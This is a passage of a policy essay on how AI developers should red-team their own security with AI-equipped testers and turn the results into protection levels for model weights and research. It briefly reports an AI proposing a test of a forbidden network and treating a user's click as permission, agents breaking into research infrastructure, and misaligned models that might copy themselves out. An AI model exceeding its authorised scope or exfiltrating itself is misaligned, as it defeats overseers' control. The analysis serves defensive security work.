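OpenAI set the subject of the test, but EconoTimes' short account doesn't specify who chooses the particular connections. If Hacktron chooses, it can follow whatever looks weakest, as it did in July, whereas a list from OpenAI might omit the next forgotten forum. Permission is a problem either way, because many of the services belong to other companies. Hacktron could attack OpenAI's side of a connection, but the July attack began on the other side. To cover the whole route, OpenAI would need the service's owner to agree, or would have to give Hacktron the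 access that an intruder in that service would have.

The account also omits how long the work lasts, how many people do it, which class of attacker they represent, whether OpenAI's defenders know about it, and whether anyone will publish the results. "Wider access" means the testers' AI is probably strong, but without those other facts an outsider can't tell whether this is a review of some login settings or a determined attempt to get at the company's secrets.

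Hacktron's position has changed too. In July it could publish whatever it found, and an embarrassing result was good advertising. Now it is a partner that depends on OpenAI for its best models, so it has more to lose from a quarrel. It may well report honestly to OpenAI, but the public can be less sure of hearing about a failure.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek

Anthropic has been more specific than OpenAI about the attackers it wants to stop. When it adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they were meant for capable non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, and not for states that specifically target the company. Its policy at the time called for periodic, broad and independent tests by recognised red-teamers, but didn't specify how often they should test or what AI they should have.

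Anthropic names the attacker, so a red team could test its claim by imitating an OC3 criminal group. The test would also have to cover Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

Google's internal red team is much older than its current AI models. In 2023 Google said the team simulated attackers ranging from individual criminals and malicious insiders to nation states. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND security levels for dangerous capabilities, generally SL2 for help with weapons or hacking and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations describe what future models would need and don't establish that Google has reached those levels. The framework also doesn't tie the levels to testing by a red team equipped with any particular AI.

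Meta also employs experienced attackers. In 2020 it set up Red Team X to look for flaws in other companies' products that Meta relies on, which is much the same problem the Hacktron agreement addresses. In its 2025 framework for advanced AI, Meta promises to protect models that cross its risk thresholds against hacking and theft, but only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which makes the promise hard to break.

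In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments that cover the security of their infrastructure, but in general terms. The following month, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret keys. An ordinary scan should have found it, so DeepSeek needed basic testing more urgently than better AI. DeepSeek gives away the weights of its main models, so thieves have one less reason to attack it, but it still has users' data, research insights and unreleased models to protect.

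### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing of those models. It also requires an "adequate level" of security protection for the models and their physical infrastructure, but it doesn't require developers to test that protection by having someone attack their networks.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to state which attackers their protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The chapter's measures for checking those protections include red-teaming and independent outside reviews, though companies have some choice over when and how to carry them out. The code doesn't set the testers' hours or skills, or mention what AI they should use. A company could therefore name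 a criminal group as its attacker, hire a team without AI to imitate it, and argue that it had followed the code.

OpenAI signed the code in 2025, as CIO Dive notes, and so did Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign. Because the code is voluntary, Meta can choose another way to show that it provides the adequate protection the Act requires.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly about disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to TensorFeed, the main duties are to publish a framework that covers the security of model weights and, before each release, a report that describes the role of any third-party evaluators. Neither requires developers to hire a red team. Someone who examined only whether a model can help make a weapon would count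 as a third-party evaluator, even if they never tested the company's network.

Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to have an outside team carry out an annual test attack with current AI, the state can enforce that promise. Enforcement gives published commitments some value, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to weaken them, for example by replacing "annual" with "periodic" and leaving out the use of AI.

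SB 53 is even less helpful after a theft. It counts the theft of a model as a "critical safety incident" if the theft results in death or injury, so a thief who copied the weights and quietly used them for profit might never trigger that part of the reporting duty.

As of May 2026, Illinois lawmakers had passed a bill that includes third-party audits of model safety, and it was awaiting the governor's signature, according to CIO Dive. An audit can be much more thorough than a company's own report, but a model safety auditor wouldn't necessarily attack the company's computers to test their security.

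OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European and Californian requirements. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the security part mentions encryption of unreleased weights and standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. An ISO 27001 audit examines how a company manages security, and a SOC 2 Type II report covers whether selected controls worked over a period. Both are useful to customers, but a company can pass either without anyone having tried to steal a model.

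### How secure do outsiders think developers are?

Outside estimates are few, and the best-known ones are old. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that leading AI companies could barely defend themselves against amateurs, which would be about SL1 on RAND's scale. He had seen OpenAI from the inside, but he had left on bad terms and was arguing for much stricter security.

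*AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025, estimated that its fictional leading American developer would be at about SL2 in early 2026, meaning it could keep out capable groups only if they weren't trying very hard. The forecasters based the company on real ones, but the rating was their judgement, not a test result.

Developers have strengthened their protections since then. OpenAI tightened its own again for Astra while still developing the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring, and better protection and encryption of the weights. Those measures could hold even if an intruder got into an employee's account, so the Hacktron case doesn't refute a claim that OpenAI's weights are at SL3. But a system at SL2 should probably stop a small team working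 for three days, so the case is evidence against any claim that OpenAI's internal code was at that level in July 2026.

Brockman provides a second piece of evidence from the same month, reporting that the agents in the Hugging Face incident penetrated OpenAI's own research infrastructure before they reached Hugging Face. They started inside a test environment, which few outsiders could access, though an insider or a thief who had already compromised a researcher's account might.

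A fair estimate for December 2026 is perhaps SL2 to SL3 for the weights at the leading American developers, and lower for research insights. This is a guess based on two incidents and several lists of measures. Someone with access to a few good red-team reports could quickly improve on it.

### Better models and unpublished tests

A leading developer's own testers can have better AI than almost any attacker. OpenAI was evaluating Astra by 10 August 2026, and approved customers got GPT-6 Cyber, the security model based on it, on 5 November. OpenAI's staff could therefore have been nearly three months ahead of the first outside customers. If open-weight models trail by another four to seven months, as AISI estimates, the lead over a typical criminal would be about seven to ten months. Staff can also give the model all the source code, which an attacker would have to steal first.

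That is long enough to find and fix many flaws before criminals can look for them, which may be the best argument for letting developers test themselves. The argument holds only if the security team gets the new model early and has time to act on what it finds. OpenAI's figures for the internal sprint suggest that its team had both early access and enough time at least once.

Finding flaws early makes a company safer even if the results stay private. Convincing outsiders that it is safe is harder, because a company that controls the tests can choose which ones to mention. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer runs five independent tests, each with a 50 per cent chance of a clean report. The chance that at least one report is clean is 97 per cent. If the developer publishes only that report, readers learn almost nothing about its security, even if the testers were excellent and the report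 is true.

Choosing the targets has a similar effect. OpenAI's exclusion of the forum was reasonable and public, but the only route that outsiders are known to have taken to its code started there. A company under commercial pressure could exclude targets for worse reasons, and outsiders wouldn't know if it didn't publish the scope.

Bug bounties partly correct for this, since anyone can take part and choose their own methods. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, with bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is 17 times RAND's budget for a whole OC2 operation and 26 times what Hacktron received, so it should attract serious effort. But the company still sets the scope. People who search for months and find nothing also don't file reports, so a bounty can reveal a weakness without showing how much work it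 takes to get in.

Developers have good reason to keep some results private, because describing an open route to the weights would help a thief. That reason is much weaker once they close the route, and it never applied to facts such as how long the test lasted, what access the testers started with or which AI model they used. rootxharsh and colleagues published their account 50 days after OpenAI's fix. They included the dates, the models and an hour-by-hour record of what they reached, and removed one link at OpenAI's request.

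## How should results from AI-equipped tests change the protection required?

After a red team reports, the developer has to decide what the result means for its security requirements. The developer has normally chosen a class of attacker to stop, a security level meant to stop that class, and a list of measures meant to achieve that level. If the testers get through, any of these choices could be at fault.

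If testers with AI get into the research network, that is a good reason to change the requirements only if every required measure was in place and working, because those measures no longer stop that attacker. If the testers used a password from an old file that basic security checks should have caught, the required level of protection was right and the company hadn't reached it. Testers should therefore record, for each route they used, whether a required measure was missing or faulty.

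RAND's levels rest largely on expert judgement. In their study of research insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well security measures would stop them. They compared the two in "gap scores" to show where a level was too weak or too strong. Test results could correct such scores. The experts gave their ratings around a workshop in May 2025, a few months before the first detailed reports of AI agents breaking into companies.

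### Comparing teams with and without AI

A test with AI shows what an attacker with that AI could do, but not how much the AI contributed, since the same people might have got in without it. To measure the AI's contribution, organisers can run a matched test, in which similar teams attack the same or equivalent systems, some with AI and some without. They then compare how many goals each team reached, how long it took, what it cost and when the defenders noticed.

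The trial in *Beyond Automation* is a good starting point. It used pairs of similarly experienced testers and gave each participant eight hours and a separate, identical copy of the network. The AI cost about 5 per cent as much as the participants, who each received roughly $150.

Differences in skill can easily hide the effect of AI. People with AI scored 66 on average and people without it scored 27, but the best person without AI scored 158. A developer that compared only that person with one tester who used AI would conclude that AI made testers worse.

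One solution is to have each team work both ways. But a team that attacks the same network twice already knows its way around the second time. The organisers can deal with this by using two networks and giving the teams AI in opposite orders:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | Without AI | With AI |
| Team B | With AI | Without AI |

Each network faces one attack with AI and one without, so neither an easy network nor practice from the first round favours either side. But if Team B remembers an idea that its AI suggested in the first round, it will do better in the second, without AI, and AI will look less useful than it is.

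Each team needs its own copy of each network, or the second team will find the first team's traces and defenders who are already suspicious. Lin and colleagues, who ran the Stanford comparison on a live network, also want future studies to use copies that researchers can run repeatedly. But a copy has no security staff doing their ordinary work, so a developer could compare goals, time and cost on copies, then measure detection in covert tests of the live network several months apart.

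Rule-breaking can distort the comparison too. In *Beyond Automation*, 15 of the 20 people with AI went outside the authorised scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. In one case, the AI proposed testing a forbidden network and treated the participant's selection of that option as permission. If a team reaches a goal through a forbidden system, the organisers should count that result separately, because the other team may have seen the same route but obeyed the rules.

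A matched test costs at least twice as much as an ordinary one. A developer that can afford only one team should usually give that team AI and skip the comparison, because the developer's security claim depends on whether current attackers would get in, regardless of how much AI helps them. The comparison is more useful to the people who write security standards, who need to know whether AI has changed what a whole class of attacker can do.

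### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims SL3 for its model weights, meaning it can probably stop an OC3 attacker such as a major criminal group. The developer counts the controls around its research network as one of the two independent layers of defence that SL3 requires. It hires two similar teams to stand in for the criminals, gives each a copy of the network and sets six goals. One team has the AI that such criminals are known to use. All the results are invented.

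| Goal | Team without AI | Team with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Read internal messages about unreleased research | Day 9 | Day 2 |
| Take administrative control of the research network | Not reached | Day 4 |
| Copy the main code repository | Not reached | Day 5 |
| Make a harmless change to a training run | Not reached | Day 6 |
| Get onto the server that holds the weights | Not reached | Not reached |
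| Copy a dummy weights file out of the network | Not reached | Not reached |

If the developer had hired only the team without AI, it would probably have kept its SL3 claim, because that team reached only one of the six goals, the messages, which weren't behind either layer. The team with AI reached four goals and broke through one of the layers by taking control of the research network. RAND's rule is that the system fails if any layer fails, so the developer can no longer claim SL3, even though neither team got the weights out.

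One working route through a layer is enough to support that conclusion, so it doesn't depend on statistics. A real OC3 group would also have far more time than either team had, so it could presumably do at least as much.

A statistical test can help the developer judge whether AI made the difference. The two teams reached five goals in 12 attempts. If AI had no effect, any five of the 12 attempts would have been equally likely to succeed. There are 792 ways to choose five attempts from 12, and in 96 of them the team with AI gets four or more. So chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 12 per cent of the time. This is a one-sided Fisher exact test with *p* ≈ 0.12, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

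A difference of one goal could have brought *p* below 0.05. It would have been 0.04 if the team with AI had reached five goals, or 0.03 if the other team had reached none. Even if AI really raised the chance of reaching each goal from one in six to four in six, a test of this size would produce a *p* below 0.05 only about 39 per cent of the time. With twelve goals per team and the same success rates, *p* would be about 0.02.

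The calculation also assumes that the goals are independent, which they probably aren't. Administrative control may have given the second team the code and the training run with little extra work, so the four goals it reached might represent only two separate successes. And with one team on each side, nobody can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the people, so adding teams would help more than adding goals.

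Detection could also change the conclusion. If the developer's real security staff would have noticed and removed the team with AI on its third day, that team would have reached only one goal, the same as the team without AI. The developer would then have a much better argument for keeping its claim.

### What current frameworks require

The frameworks that define these levels contain little guidance for the developer on what to do next. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed requirements for RAND's highest level, SL5. It is a first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from leading AI companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

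The draft takes its attacker, OC5, from RAND. It treats AI mainly as something to protect or guard against. It requires developers to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt their models. It also classes as an insider threat a misaligned model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems, but leaves specific measures against it to later versions. None of the requirements depends on which AI an outside attacker has.

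The draft requires tests of whether data can leave the network, but it lets each organisation decide how often to run them and doesn't specify what AI the testers should have. This is partly because the first version concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. Testers can get access to a new model in weeks, so rules about their tools can reasonably come later. But a developer could follow this version exactly and still test with outdated AI.

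Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker but are separate from the levels for weights. In the worked example, the stolen code would count against a claim of ISL3 even if the weights were safe.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of attack methods includes poisoned training data and leaks through AI coding assistants, but has no entry for attackers who use AI agents to break in. At ISL4, secrets sit in separately guarded compartments. Independent assessors and red teams try to breach each compartment, and assessors return to check the fixes. The requirements don't cover the testers' AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to revisit their judgements as AI improves, but they don't name a date or an event that would prompt a review.

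### Four possible responses

The developer in the example should **fix the routes and retest**, whatever else it decides. Repairs are usually the cheapest and quickest response, and they reduce the danger even if AI had nothing to do with the result. But they deal only with the routes the testers happened to find. Suppose a network has ten routes to something valuable, and each test finds 40 per cent of those that remain. If the developer fixes everything found in each test, about six routes will be left after the first, and the average won't fall below one until after the fifth. A retest that only checks the old flaws would miss the remaining routes, so the testers also need to search for others.

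**SL3 could stay the same, with current AI included in the definition of OC3.** RAND's definition doesn't restrict what an OC3 attacker buys with its $1 million, so it arguably already includes AI. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network cost $168, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs if the attacker could get the model without its safeguards. If the definition stated which AI the attacker has, a developer couldn't claim SL3 based on a test that imitated criminals as they were in 2024.

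Redefining the class would change what SL3 means from year to year. A claim would need a date, such as "SL3 against OC3 attackers as of December 2026", and older claims would need new tests. Someone would also have to decide what AI each class has. If developers decided for themselves, they would be tempted to choose weak models. A public body such as the NCSC or AISI could instead publish a description of each class's AI every few months, based on what it sees attackers using.

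A company that fails the test at SL3 could be required to move to SL4, which already has a list of measures. These would also cover attacks that the test didn't try. The higher level may also be the right choice if AI lets ten criminals do the work of a hundred people, which is the size of an OC4 operation.

But many of the extra measures have little to do with AI. At ISL4, for example, staff face travel restrictions and searches when they leave secure areas, and some rooms need shielding against radio signals. These measures are sensible defences against spies, but expensive for a company whose testers got in through badly set permissions. The top level costs far more. IFP, an American think tank, estimates in its proposal for a national programme to reach SL5 that full-scale secure data centres would need tens of billions of dollars and government help.

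The developer could instead adopt the higher-level measures that work regardless of how fast or clever the attacker is. The best example is SL4's hardware limit on outgoing data. With a limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size a year, an attacker would need 20 years to copy all of them, even with AI. Thiergart and colleagues rely on such a limit to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave, and it does almost nothing to protect research insights.

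**The protection required should include a margin for models that will appear before the next test.** Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best models. If a developer tests once a year with the best model available, then for the last five to eight months of that year criminals could have a better model than its testers used. The developer could allow for this by fixing attack routes that only the strongest model can find, or by giving testers extra time or access as a rough substitute for a better model. It could also test more often. IFP proposes quarterly government-led exercises against strategically important AI systems, so each new test would come before open-weight models caught up with the model used in the last one, even if they were only four months behind.

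A margin can waste money on defending against attacks that never become practical, and nobody knows how large it should be. Giving testers extra access is also a poor way to simulate a better model, because it lets them skip steps, while a better model might find a new way to attack. A developer should report the margin separately so that readers can distinguish the testers' results from the company's guesses.

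In the worked example, the developer should withdraw its SL3 claim, fix the four routes and retest with a new team that has AI. It should also state which AI it assumes an OC3 attacker has. Moving the whole company to SL4 would be premature because the test covered only six goals and used one team. The case for SL4 would be much stronger if a second team broke through a layer by a new route while every SL3 measure was working.

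### Cost, defenders' AI and basic failures

A model release can trigger a test without triggering a higher security level. The developer would raise its level only if tests kept showing that the existing measures were inadequate. Critics can fairly object that no company could raise its level after every release, since a secure building alone takes years. For a test, twenty median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $3,400, plus staff time to set them up and watch them.

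Measures that take a long time to put in place are a harder problem, because by the time a test shows they are needed, it may be too late to start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need the higher security levels to start early on buildings, staff vetting and supply chains. This gives a company the option of moving up later and costs much less than operating at the higher level all the time.

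Strengthening only the attacker in a test may be reasonable for now, even though defenders also gain from AI. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will benefit more in the near term, although it sees long-term potential for AI in security. IFP gives a plausible reason: attackers can use a new tool at once, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate its introduction to critical systems.

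If a red team with AI attacks a live network that the developer also defends with AI, the result already reflects what both sides gained from AI, so there is no need to settle this argument in general. The objection does apply to tests on copies that lack the company's usual monitoring, and to raising requirements because a model did well on a cyber range with no defenders.

The strongest objection to requiring more protection is that many findings are basic failures. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, careless settings and compromised software packages, mainly because of defenders' mistakes. If testers with AI get in this way, the company needs to fix those mistakes, and it might neglect any added measures too.

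This is usually right about a single finding, but less convincing if the same kind of failure keeps coming back. A large company will always have some forgotten passwords. A monthly check for them might have been enough against human attackers, but it is far too slow against an agent. The appropriate change would be to add a time limit, such as requiring the company to find and cancel an exposed password within an hour. That would make SL3 more demanding without adding anything from SL4.

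### What a test report should state

Each of these decisions requires the report to state what the testers had to work with. The entries below are invented, but they show that the essential facts take up little space.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | GPT-6.2 Astra, released November 2026, and one DeepSeek Flash model |
| Harness | A commercial product with up to 20 agents and an automatic check on findings |
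| People | Six testers, four of whom had used the harness for at least six months |
| Spending | $9,400 on AI for 56 runs; 720 hours of testers' time |
| Safeguards | Reduced refusals; the models refused 31 requests, and testers did 24 of those steps by hand |
| Starting access | One engineer's account, but no source code |
| Limits | No bribery or attacks on suppliers; a gateway blocked 12 steps |
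| Detection | Security staff noticed on day 3 and removed the testers five hours later |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or sooner if an open-weight model takes over AISI's hardened network |

The name of the model isn't enough to judge the risk. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) finds that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen sells cyber security services, but the differences between harnesses in the Stanford comparison support this finding.

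A test report should break spending down into runs and hours, because a clean result after two short runs is much weaker evidence than one after fifty long ones. It should also include the number of refusals, because refusals can leave parts of an attack untested. In the table, seven steps were never tried because the models refused and nobody did them by hand. If one of those steps was copying data out of the network, the test provides no evidence about the last stage of a theft.

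Each finding should also come with the evidence for it. The 20 participants with AI in *Beyond Automation* left 2,250 record files, and the evidence for a single finding was often spread across several of them. One participant's report identified the wrong machine as the source of stolen passwords. A developer acting on such a report could spend its effort on the wrong machine and leave the vulnerable one unfixed.

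A report needs an expiry condition, the least familiar item on the list, because its findings can go out of date within months. Aguirre and colleagues finished RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots in January 2026 and found that the chatbots gave little benefit. By April, the agents that Sperisen and colleagues examined had made that finding obsolete.

A test report should expire before attackers are likely to have a model as good as the testers'. For a test with the best closed model, that means about four months. Attackers' tools could improve suddenly before then, so the report should also name an event that outsiders can check and that would make it lapse early. It should lapse too if the developer makes a major change to the tested systems, such as moving its weights to a new data centre.

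Only the reassuring findings in a report should expire. If testers failed to reach the weights in December, their failure is weaker evidence each month that attackers would fail too. If they succeeded, the route should be treated as open until the developer closes it and a retest confirms the fix.
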